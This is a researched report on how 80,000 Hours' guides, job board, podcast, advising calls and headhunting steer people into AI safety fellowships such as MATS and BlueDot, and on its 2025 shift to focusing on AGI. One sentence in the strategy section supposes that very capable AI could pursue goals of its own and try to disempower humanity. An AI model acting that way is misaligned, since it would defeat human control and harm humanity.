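# 80,000 Hours as a route into AI safety fellowships

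## What 80,000 Hours is and what the fellowships offer

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation runs a website, a podcast, a video channel and a job board, talks to people one-on-one about their plans, and sends hiring managers lists of candidates. Since early 2025 it has focused nearly all its new work on careers that might help the world handle very capable artificial intelligence. Readers persuaded by the advice often go on to a training programme rather than a job. Two of the best known are MATS, a selective research fellowship, and BlueDot Impact's online courses.

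### From a lecture to an independent nonprofit

By its own account, 80,000 Hours began with a lecture in February 2011. Its founders, Ben Todd and William MacAskill, were about to leave Oxford and had found little career advice about which jobs do the most good, so they presented their own early answers. Several people in the audience changed their career plans, and several asked them to start an organisation. They ran it part-time that year, at first as High Impact Careers, and hired a full-time team in 2012.

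80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, a neighbouring Oxford group that encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, wanted a joint legal entity so that they could pay staff. In December 2011 the people running the two groups voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill expected the name to be used only on paperwork, but within a couple of years their movement had become known as effective altruism.

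That movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes a research field and a practical community that both aim to find the best ways of doing good and act on them. People in the movement look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and try not to favour people merely for being nearby or similar to themselves. This has led them to malaria nets, factory farming, pandemic preparedness and, increasingly, AI.

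AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its technical side includes alignment research, which *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes as work on building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Another part, usually called AI governance, concerns the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use these systems. The field is small, with a few thousand alignment researchers according to *Effective altruism in depth*.

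The joint charity founded in 2011 later took the name Effective Ventures and became the legal entity behind many projects. Escape the City's recruitment listing *Effective Ventures Foundation* includes BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) among them, so two organisations that now train newcomers once shared a parent charity with 80,000 Hours. The arrangement came under strain after the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Howie Lempel, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, left to run Effective Ventures' British arm after the collapse and did not return.

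In December 2023 80,000 Hours decided to become independent. Its *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* gives mostly administrative reasons, but also cites the financial, legal and reputational risks of depending on other entities. The separation took effect on 1 April 2025 and produced two bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit, runs the website, podcast, job board and advising. The 80,000 Hours Foundation takes donations and owns the intellectual property. It was registered as a charity on 7 March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *80,000 Hours Foundation* entry. 80,000 Hours wanted two bodies because some of its work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what the Commission considers clearly charitable.

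80,000 Hours kept its ties to effective altruism when it left Effective Ventures. All of Effective Ventures' projects were leaving, and its *Trustees' Report* (2024) already anticipated that the British charity would wind down. 80,000 Hours appointed two boards, largely from effective altruism circles (80,000 Hours, 2025). The chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, by then a separate organisation, sits on both.

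80,000 Hours has grown quickly, from the equivalent of 14.7 full-time workers and about $3.2 million in spending in 2020 to 36.8 workers and about $10.4 million in 2024, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. By early 2026 it had 50 staff. Its *Half-year update* lists twelve people in career services, which covers advising calls, the job board and headhunting, and seventeen who made the podcast, the videos and the website. Advisers can ask callers afterwards what they went on to do, but someone who listened to a few podcast episodes and applied to a fellowship a year later is much harder to trace. This makes it harder to count the people who reach fellowships through 80,000 Hours.

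### Why newcomers train first

AI safety offers newcomers less guidance than older professions do. BlueDot Impact says its founders, at Cambridge in 2021, found "no courses, no career paths, and few people to talk to". One of them, Jamie Bernardi, says in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that it took him four years to reach the forefront of the field, and gives this as his reason for wanting a faster way in.

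AI safety courses now exist, but jobs in the field are hard to get. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reports that MATS hires only about 2% of applicants even for operations roles, such as finance or personnel, which he thinks often need no special knowledge of AI safety. He argues that jobs that depend on specialist skills, knowledge or connections are even more selective. A physics graduate with a strong interest in AI safety may lack all three, with no research in the field to show an employer and nobody in it to vouch for her.

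A good fellowship supplies most of what is missing at once. Robert Krzyzanowski, a former fellow quoted in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, arrived with an interest in alignment but few relevant skills and little idea of how to begin. He left with finished research and collaborators. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, the safety organisation he leads, exists because of the programme, where its founders got to know and trust one another. MATS chose these stories to attract applicants, so they are evidence of how the training helps when it works, but not of how often it works.

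Not everyone needs the training route, which is mainly for people whose record doesn't yet show how able they are. 80,000 Hours assumes that older people can often contribute to its priority problems sooner than younger ones, and an experienced security engineer may well go straight to a job.

### An open course and a selective fellowship

BlueDot Impact and MATS often appear in the same list of recommendations, but they do different things for very different numbers of people.

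BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses in small groups that move through the material together. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most people start with a course on where AI is heading and what might make it go well, then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. People have to apply, but the intake is large, and BlueDot says more than 10,000 people have taken a course. It began as the Cambridge reading groups of 2021. These became a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and the team that ran it founded BlueDot in August 2022. BlueDot now also runs in-person programmes and gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving a job to enter the field.

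Participants can finish a BlueDot course in the evenings, but MATS is full-time and normally lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Fellows work on a research project under an established researcher, often from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* programme description, fellows get at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium. Those who do well can apply to continue for another six to twelve months with funding, and most who apply succeed.

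Applying to MATS takes months. According to MATS, applicants first submit short essays and the names of two referees, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance apply to particular mentors, but on the experimental machine learning track they first take standardised assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors then interview candidates, often set further tasks, and rank those they want to work with. A matching procedure combines these rankings with the applicants' own. About one in 23 first-stage applicants got a place in summer 2025, based on figures in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

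MATS started in late 2021 as a trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The initials then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", ML being machine learning. The only mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants were paid for ten hours a week over six weeks, during which they worked through his reading list and each rewrote and extended an existing piece of research. Hubinger then judged who should go on to original work. The Summer 2022 cohort, the first at full scale, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. For summer 2026, MATS planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and that year it also moved from two cohorts a year to three. It now counts 631 alumni.

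To find the first participants for its trial, SERI MATS asked the discussion leaders of the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course to name promising people. It described its purpose as helping people get from a reading group of that kind to a job. The path from BlueDot to MATS is therefore older than BlueDot itself, and 80,000 Hours is only one of the ways onto it.

Several other programmes also lead into AI safety work. SPAR pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time, remote research. ERA runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. GovAI brings fellows to London for three months of work on AI governance and policy; in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the projects come from GovAI or partner organisations and fall outside traditional research. People can take part in more than one programme. Naci Cankaya, now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked under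 one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. When someone like that takes a job in AI safety, each programme can fairly count a success, and so can whoever first pointed the person towards the field, so adding up everyone's successes would count the same people several times.

### One funder, many of the figures

80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot Impact all receive money from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and has supported MATS since the Stanford trial. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records about $1 million for the second cohort alone, and Kidd more recently called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in donations from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and $60 million from the field's next largest funder, Longview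 Philanthropy. When 80,000 Hours' new boards took office in 2025, one member worked at Open Philanthropy and had earlier managed the charity's advising team, and Longview's chief operating officer chaired the trustees.

None of this is improper, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few thousand people, but it affects how much weight the evidence deserves, because most of the available figures come from these four bodies. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. BlueDot reports that a quarter of its graduates find what it calls impactful roles within six months. More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they changed their career plans because of it. Each organisation is reporting its own success, and the funder that might check their work would also be assessing its own grants. 80,000 Hours is at least candid about the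 problem. It warned readers that its 2025 review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because setbacks are harder to write about clearly.

A student can watch a video, read the website, take a BlueDot course and end up at MATS, and some people have done roughly that. People disagree about how much 80,000 Hours contributes. It may supply a large share of the fellows, or a modest share compared with friends, university groups and the programmes' own advertising. Even a large share would make little difference if the same people would have found MATS a few months later without help, which is quite possible for anyone who already reads a lot about AI risk. Because 80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, a sceptic can also suspect that it mostly moves committed effective altruists from one part of the movement to another. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of that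 movement but maintains that its audience is much wider.

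## How articles, job listings, podcasts and advising calls lead people to fellowships

Someone reading 80,000 Hours' guides can find MATS or GovAI by name within minutes, while a podcast listener may hear about AI risk for months before anyone suggests applying for anything. This makes it harder to learn from fellows how they got there, because people probably remember a link they clicked last month better than an interview they heard two years ago.

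### Guides and reading lists

80,000 Hours publishes guides to particular lines of work, which it calls career reviews. *AI safety technical research*, its guide for researchers, advises beginners to learn Python, then the maths behind deep learning and the basics of machine learning, and only then to read about AI safety. At that stage it suggests ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering skills safety research needs, and the alignment course from AGI Safety Fundamentals, which BlueDot grew out of. It mentions MATS much later, in its advice for people who want more engineering practice before they change careers, with one sentence on the kind of research MATS mentors do. 80,000 Hours also tells strong software engineers that they could apply for supporting roles in research right now, even without a background in machine learning.

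80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) is more useful for readers who want names rather than a syllabus. 80,000 Hours chose its 67 entries with its advisers to reflect what they most often recommend. The section on courses begins with ARENA's curriculum and BlueDot's alignment course. The fellowships section lists ten programmes, and the first five are Anthropic's fellowship, MATS, the Astra Fellowship (run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation), LASR Labs and SPAR. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the order or say who would suit which programme. This is a gap because someone with a job and a family might manage SPAR's part-time remote research but not three months in Berkeley.

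80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026) is more useful here, because most of its fellowships come with a place and a length. BlueDot's Frontier AI Governance course is the first entry under courses and part-time projects. The fellowships then run roughly from the lightest commitment to the heaviest:

- SPAR and the Future Impact Group take people part-time from anywhere in the world.
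- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, offers a full-time summer in Washington or remotely.
- GovAI's fellowship lasts three months, and the policy streams at MATS and Astra last three months or more.
- RAND, a large American policy research organisation, takes fellows for at least a year, as do Horizon and TechCongress, which are both based in Washington.

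There are also separate entries for lawyers and for people in Europe.

The policy career reviews recommend a rather different set of fellowships. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* calls fellowships "among the best ways to enter policy work", but the ones it recommends are all American, and several are general government or science programmes, such as the Presidential Management Fellowship. It mentions GovAI only as a place to work. 80,000 Hours also suggests a simple test for aspiring policy researchers: write some analysis, publish it on a blog and ask people with good judgement what they think. It advises anyone who has had no encouragement after about a month to stop working alone, and says they might do better in a fellowship or on a graduate course, with mentors and colleagues. This is sensible, but someone whose independent work has impressed nobody will struggle to get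 into a selective fellowship.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* also recommends fellowships as a way in, and links to current ones on the job board. Its audience is narrower because most federal jobs require American citizenship and many of the fellowships require an advanced degree. Both policy reviews list BlueDot's governance course first among their resources for learning more. The course takes about a week of full-time study, a much smaller commitment than any of the fellowships.

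80,000 Hours' review *AI safety fieldbuilding* covers the work of recruiting, training and supporting other people who work on AI safety, which includes running MATS or working at 80,000 Hours. It presents MATS and SPAR as the natural programmes for a budding researcher, and Horizon and IAPS for someone interested in policy, but 80,000 Hours thinks too many capable people choose those routes. It cites an estimate from Constellation and Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, against about 300 in other kinds of fellowships. IAPS got thousands of applicants for a single round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to organise the programme.

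80,000 Hours advises would-be fieldbuilders to look for a job first. Its other main suggestion is a fieldbuilding fellowship, and it names two. The Generator Residency gives people three months to launch a new idea, and the Pathfinder Fellowship trains students to build AI safety groups at their universities. Most Pathfinder participants so far have gone on to pursue research anyway.

This shows what 80,000 Hours recommends, but not how many people act on it. 80,000 Hours counted 6.6 million visits to its website in 2024 and about 157,000 hours spent on its written content, an average of less than a minute and a half per visit. The career reviews run to thousands of words, so most visitors can't have read one from start to finish. The short lists and the links in the reviews to the job board and advising form probably direct more people to programmes than the full text of the reviews does.

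### The job board

The job board lists specific openings that people can apply for by a deadline. 80,000 Hours finds these openings by regularly checking the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and by taking suggestions from experts, staff and the public. A staff member then decides whether each role could help someone work on an important problem, or build the skills and connections to do so later. This normally takes less than a minute if the organisation and type of role are familiar. Unfamiliar ones take longer and sometimes involve an outside expert.

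80,000 Hours says it endorses the roles it lists, not the organisations offering them, and that an unlisted role may be just as good. It lists fewer openings outside Britain and the United States and may not have heard of a new organisation, so a fellowship in its first year could easily be missing.

Users can sort the listings in several ways. The "New" setting puts the latest day's listings first, and within each day 80,000 Hours moves some of the roles it rates highly towards the top. Two other settings combine its rating with the age of the listing:

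score = 1000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^k

In the "Recent Ranked" setting, the exponent k is 1.8, so a listing's score falls by a factor of about 63 between day one and day ten. In "Ranked", k is 1.1 and the score falls by a factor of about 13. Under either setting, a fellowship that takes applications for a month will drop far down the list well before its deadline, however highly 80,000 Hours rates it. Someone browsing late in the month would do better to sort by closing date.

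80,000 Hours tags job listings by the experience they call for. Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, counted the biosecurity roles it posted in 2025 and found 32 tagged purely as entry-level and 73 tagged for people with five to nine years' experience. Biosecurity may not be typical, but the small number of entry-level roles gives some idea of why newcomers end up looking at training.

The 80,000 Hours job board includes some listings mainly for what a person would learn, and puts them in a "Career development" category that users can hide. 80,000 Hours has also gathered what it considers the top courses, fellowships and internships of this kind on a collections page. The page suits someone who has decided to train but hasn't chosen a programme, and who might otherwise scroll past hundreds of jobs she can't yet get. The job board had a "See Collections" tab in May 2025, but by August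 2026 it had an "Opportunities" tab instead.

People looking for a job can arrive at 80,000 Hours through its job board and find its argument about AI afterwards. According to *Open position*, an older 80,000 Hours recruitment notice for its head of job board, the board was the second most common way into the website, after the homepage. The board's entry for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship, lists two open roles alongside links to 80,000 Hours' guides to AI policy and its article on preventing an AI catastrophe.

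People also find 80,000 Hours' listings through other sites. The course site AI Safety Fundamentals closed its job board and, in *Working on AI Safety*, sends people to 80,000 Hours' board instead. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* takes most of its openings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another career-advice organisation. Someone can therefore apply to a fellowship through a listing that 80,000 Hours found and checked, and truthfully say they found it somewhere else.

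80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies on its job board in 2024, up from 1,820 in 2020, and clicks through to them rose from 146,532 to 961,519. That is about 175 clicks per vacancy, roughly double the 2020 figure. These totals cover all openings, not just fellowships, and don't measure applications. They do show that people see the fellowships listed on the board, and 80,000 Hours credits the board with some placements at MATS and Horizon.

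### The podcast

Very few podcast listeners are likely to be looking for a fellowship. 80,000 Hours released 45 interviews in 2024, and people spent about 375,000 hours listening to or watching them. Most interviews with AI researchers are about the research, but the guests also show what a career in the field looks like.

In its technical research review, 80,000 Hours links to around twenty such podcast episodes. In one, Neel Nanda gives advice to people who want to work at an AI company. He leads a team at Google DeepMind that tries to work out what happens inside AI models. Another features Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation, Apollo Research, came out of MATS. Listeners who like his work have a good reason to look up how he started, whether or not he recommends the programme on air.

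Other episodes deal with careers directly. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* introduces a 2026 conversation with co-founder Benjamin Todd, who goes through three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argues that people at different career stages needn't all bet on the earliest date. This matters to anyone wondering whether there is still time to train, because a new graduate can gain a lot from a few months' preparation that a senior official may not need.

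80,000 Hours may ask podcast listeners to apply for an advising call. In the notes to an episode about its advising team, it told regular listeners that it was "especially likely" to want to speak with them. A listener who applied might hear about a fellowship from an adviser some weeks later. If she then got in, both the podcast and the call would have helped lead her there, but she might well credit only the call.

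### Advising calls

An advising call starts with a form that takes about ten minutes, according to 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*. If the advisers think they can help, they send a link to book a time and ask for more information. The applicant then discusses her plans with an adviser by video. 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* adds that the adviser sometimes stays in touch afterwards.

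On the call, an adviser can explain which AI safety roles are hard to fill and where someone with the caller's background would be most useful. 80,000 Hours built its published lists from its advisers' usual recommendations, so the lists are probably the best guide to which programmes an adviser will mention. A machine learning graduate is likely to hear about MATS, and a law student about the fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI. The adviser also judges which of these suits the caller, and whether she needs a fellowship at all.

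Advisers also introduce people to one another. Zac Kenton, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* that these introductions "played a big part" in getting him an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. An introduction can help a lot when a single researcher decides whom to take on. It should matter less at a programme like MATS, which tests applicants and uses a matching procedure, but talking to someone who has worked with a mentor could still help applicants choose whom to apply to.

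Most people who apply for an advising call never get one. According to 80,000 Hours' figures for 2020 to 2024, applications grew more than tenfold while the number of calls levelled off.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

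The last column is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, because people can apply more than once and some calls don't begin with an application. Even so, calls have clearly become harder to get. *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2022, said the advisers were speaking with about half of those who applied. By 2024 there was roughly one call for every seven applications.

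This was partly deliberate, because 80,000 Hours raised its bar for accepting applications, which it says cut the number of calls by about 20%. It gives a shortage of advisers as one of the reasons. But the growth in applications matters more. To keep to the 2021 ratio of calls to applications, the advisers would have needed to hold about 3,600 calls in 2024. At the end of 2025 there were four advisers, aiming for roughly 300 calls in the following quarter. In 2024, people who had calls rated them 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness.

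While accepting a smaller share of applicants, 80,000 Hours also began to approach people itself. It now offers calls to "talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon", whether or not they have applied. An experienced engineer who could start useful work within months may need an introduction to an employer more than a fellowship. A second-year student has more use for a training programme, but is easier to turn down under a higher bar. If advisers do turn such students down, calls will increasingly go to people who can skip the fellowships, and students will depend more on the written lists.

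Software may meet some of the demand that advising calls can't. In late 2025 80,000 Hours launched a trial version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get career advice. It is part of a new user portal that also recommends jobs and tracks applications. Anyone can now use an AI adviser on the 80,000 Hours page *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* without applying. They can ask questions such as which summer internship to choose, and upload a CV for tailored suggestions. 80,000 Hours calls it experimental and warns that its answers don't necessarily represent the organisation's views. It can suggest a programme to someone whose application for a call was rejected, but it can't vouch for them to a researcher, which for some callers is the most valuable thing an adviser does.

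### Headhunting and the traffic the other way

Headhunting begins with an employer who has a vacancy. 80,000 Hours first offered the service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising achieved more for the money. It resumed the service in 2023, when it knew many more candidates and there were more AI safety jobs to fill. 80,000 Hours ran 129 searches and sent hiring managers 3,960 names in 2024. It doesn't pitch the jobs to candidates or help employers assess the candidates.

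Until recently, each search took a member of staff between two and five hours. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced a version where the hiring manager fills in a form, a language model draws up a list and a person checks it, which takes about five minutes of human work in total. The number of searches soon reached 100 in a quarter, more than double the previous record. By the end of the year, though, 80,000 Hours was focusing on searches that a person leads with help from AI, because it had decided that a few excellent searches for the most important organisations were worth more than many good ones.

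According to Lucia De Santis, who coordinated a hiring announcement for 80,000 Hours in August 2026, an AI system now searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates to produce a first list, which a headhunter refines. In the most recent quarter, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. The service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

80,000 Hours earlier reported 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025. It had learned of 24 placements where the search made some difference, only about one for every twenty searches. It looked closely at 15 cases from the first part of 2025. In each, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. This is a fairly demanding test, and stronger than asking people whether the service was useful, although the employer might still have found someone else just as good. 80,000 Hours also counts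 "strong new leads", people a hiring manager contacted and hadn't previously known about. There were 647 of these in the last quarter of 2025, when the team had deliberately scaled back its searches.

The main limit is the database's coverage. According to De Santis, about half of the people who get the jobs 80,000 Hours searches for were never in it. She was therefore advertising for someone to run the database, at a salary of £112,000 to £130,000 in London, whose duties would include building partnerships with fellowships. Fellowships are a good source of candidates because a programme such as MATS has already tested its fellows and watched them do research for three months, and many of them are about to look for work.

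80,000 Hours sends newcomers to fellowships, and it wants the fellowships to send it candidates for employers. A former fellow getting a job through headhunting is a success for 80,000 Hours, but it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours led them to the fellowship. They may have joined on a friend's advice and discovered 80,000 Hours only afterwards.

### First contact and the final push

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes how Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, went through several of these stages. Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds 80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot, asked Brewer and others whose work she considers valuable how they had come to do it.

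Before university, Brewer searched the internet for career advice and found 80,000 Hours, then read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's book on effective altruism. At Oxford, Brewer attended the student effective altruism group's events and helped run some of its programme. Some friends from the group took AI safety seriously, and Brewer became interested by arguing with them. Then someone in the group told Brewer to apply for the ERA fellowship, then called CERI. Brewer spent a summer there thinking about AI safety with other people, then did a fellowship at GovAI, which was even more helpful. Brewer applied to Open Philanthropy around graduation.

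Brewer's first contact was with 80,000 Hours, and the final push towards ERA came from a person in Oxford. Several things happened in between, including the arguments that changed Brewer's mind about AI. Brewer could accurately have named the student group if ERA had asked how applicants heard of the programme, and 80,000 Hours if a survey had asked how people first came across this set of ideas. Using only one of those answers to divide up the credit would be misleading.

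Brewer does not include 80,000 Hours among the things that mattered most. The first was having people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety. Brewer guesses that this brought forward a serious interest in the subject by about six months, which led to the summer fellowship. GovAI also mattered, because Brewer spent time with others doing the work and made contacts there. But people may undervalue their earliest influences. They can easily forget an online search they did before university, even if it is the reason they later went to a particular student group.

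A personal contact also prompted Adam Kaufman, another of Bergal's examples, to apply for a fellowship. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety team and met Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, at one of its retreats. After they talked, Kaufman applied to MATS, did the programme at Redwood and stayed on to work there. His account doesn't mention 80,000 Hours. Bergal published nine of these stories, and four of the nine people went through MATS, ERA or GovAI. Of those four people's accounts, only Brewer's mentions 80,000 Hours.

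Nine people are too few to show how common any route is, and Bergal says she picked the examples herself. She used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise most of the stories, though the comments on what mattered are in people's own words. Many of these people got involved in 2022 or earlier. She thinks newcomers in those years more often arrived through effective altruism, and that people now more often come across AI safety directly. Someone following Brewer's path today might go from a video or a web page to a BlueDot course without joining a student group.

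80,000 Hours has published its own career stories, which it calls plan changes. Its review lists Neel Nanda's and Ethan Perez's among those added between 2023 and mid-2025. The review gives no details about Perez beyond his name, so it isn't evidence that he went through a fellowship. Nanda described his route in detail to Bergal, and it didn't include a fellowship. When he had a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year, he was already part of the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

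The adviser persuaded him that he was being too much of a perfectionist, and that he could find out more about AI safety without being sure he wanted to work on it for the rest of his life. The call also put him in touch with people already doing the work. He says he knew some of them before but had lacked the initiative to contact them himself. After graduating in 2020, he came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of back-to-back internships in AI safety instead, one of them at DeepMind. MATS didn't exist yet, but the year gave him much of what a fellowship now gives others. He met people in the field, learned skills and came to see AI safety as a possible job. He then took a position at Anthropic.

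## The case for concentrating on AI

When Nanda had his call, 80,000 Hours already ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem, as it had since 2016, but its staff still spent much of their time on other subjects. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that 80,000 Hours would now put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. In April, 80,000 Hours published a nearly identical version, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, on its own website.

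### Why AI, and why now

Bowerman's first premise was that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. He called this "far from guaranteed", but said it would be much sooner than most of his colleagues would have predicted five years earlier. He cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might stop AI systems from scaling up, the views of insiders at the top AI companies, and a discussion by another research group, Convergence Analysis, of the arguments on both sides.

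The Metaculus forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement pointed out that an AI could meet the question's definition of AGI by passing a handful of tests, such as coding benchmarks and a task to assemble a complicated model car. It wouldn't have to work on anything for days or weeks, or learn a new task as fast as a person. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy". He had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved, and a colleague put the move at more than 25 years since 2022, from the late 2050s to 2030. The size of that move doesn't show that forecasters were right to change their minds.

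The second premise is that the risks are grave. The Forum post largely assumed this, but 80,000 Hours explained it in its May 2026 strategy. Very capable AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power or design extremely powerful weapons. It could also have goals of its own and try to disempower humanity. In the worst cases, humanity would go extinct or lose the ability to shape its future. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, a February 2026 article from 80,000 Hours, compares AI with the plough and the steam engine, which changed how people lived in ways their ancestors could not have imagined.

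Third, few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours counts a few thousand, compared with millions working on conventional social issues.

Fourth, governments and companies are still writing the rules. Someone who joins a policy team before a law passes can influence its contents, which may be much harder to change afterwards. This is a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on AGI arriving by any particular year.

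The last premise is about 80,000 Hours itself. Bowerman wrote that it had an opportunity to help more people act while this window was open, but said little about why a career adviser was the right organisation to do it. The 2026 strategy gives more reasons. People spend a huge part of their lives at work, some careers do far more good than others, and most career advice doesn't compare them on that basis. Advice that does could therefore redirect a lot of effort with few resources. Speed also matters. One reason 80,000 Hours restarted headhunting in 2023 was that programmes with quick results look better if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) may come soon.

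Someone could accept all five premises and still want 80,000 Hours to cover several problems. The step from "AI is the most pressing problem" to "we should concentrate on it" depends on the team being small. 80,000 Hours said it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, so each new article on another subject would take the place of one about AI. Bowerman explicitly rejected the stronger claim that everyone should work on AI. He welcomed other organisations' work on animal welfare, global health and effective altruism in general, and suggested that someone might start a career service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

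His colleagues also considered putting the AI material on a separate website. Arden Koehler, who runs the web team, leaned against it. A new site would take time to find an audience, and she didn't think the existing one should claim to give people the key facts about high-impact careers while saying little about the possibility that AI would soon transform the world.

### By 2030, within a decade, or by 2040

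80,000 Hours has stated its expectations about timing in at least three ways, and they are easy to misread as a steady retreat.

The Forum post called AGI "by 2030" plausible. That is a weak forecast, but it has larger practical implications. Bowerman suggested that people working on any cause consider plans that would produce results sooner, and he wanted a faster-moving culture at 80,000 Hours. On this view, a fellowship has an obvious advantage over a PhD, because someone who did MATS and then its longest extension would finish within about fifteen months, whereas a student who started a five-year doctorate in 2025 would graduate in 2030.

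The website used the same date until January 2026, but now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it still finds 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and that it gives neither period a probability above 50%. So it thinks AGI will probably not arrive by 2030, but it doesn't say whether AGI by 2035 is more likely than not. The new wording leaves more room for slower preparation, such as a graduate degree, though it still favours people who can contribute within a few years.

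Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the field's AGI timelines lengthened in the second half of 2025. They then shortened after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 convinced many programmers that they could leave an AI to do substantial projects alone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, he was impressed but not fully convinced. He noted that AI had improved most on tasks a computer can check automatically, and he counted its weaker performance on messy, real-world work among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

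In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks will "likely" exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. This is a later date but a firmer claim, because "likely" normally means more likely than not. 80,000 Hours chose a conservative date so that the document wouldn't become outdated, and asks readers not to treat the date as its current view. Still, using that date commits 80,000 Hours to the view that its strategy makes sense even if AGI takes until the late 2030s. In that case, someone who finished a fellowship in 2027 would have more than ten years to use what they learned.

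Two months later, 80,000 Hours' job board team gave a shorter estimate again. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) calls transformative AI "quite plausible" within five years, or by about 2031, which is close to Bowerman's initial estimate.

### What changed in each service

80,000 Hours staff are supposed to choose what to work on by how much it would help AI go better, rather than how much it has to do with AI. Preventing pandemics can pass this test, since AI may help people design dangerous pathogens. Some work on AI would fail it, and Koehler agreed with a critic that stopping petty AI scams doesn't really count.

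80,000 Hours stopped nearly all new writing on problems unrelated to AI and said it would do "little to no" research into careers outside AI. It kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, but warned that it might promote the non-AI ones less. It also went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, for which it already had a contract.

The web team added a section on AI, with an article arguing that AGI could arrive by 2030. It wrote new guides to AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI and the possibility that people gradually lose influence to AI systems. By September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed nine AI career paths, from technical research to grantmaking, followed by eight others, including journalism and nuclear security. Factory farming, global health and climate change were still among the site's seven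 "core problems". Koehler cancelled an update to the site's article on building effective altruism to spend the time on AI.

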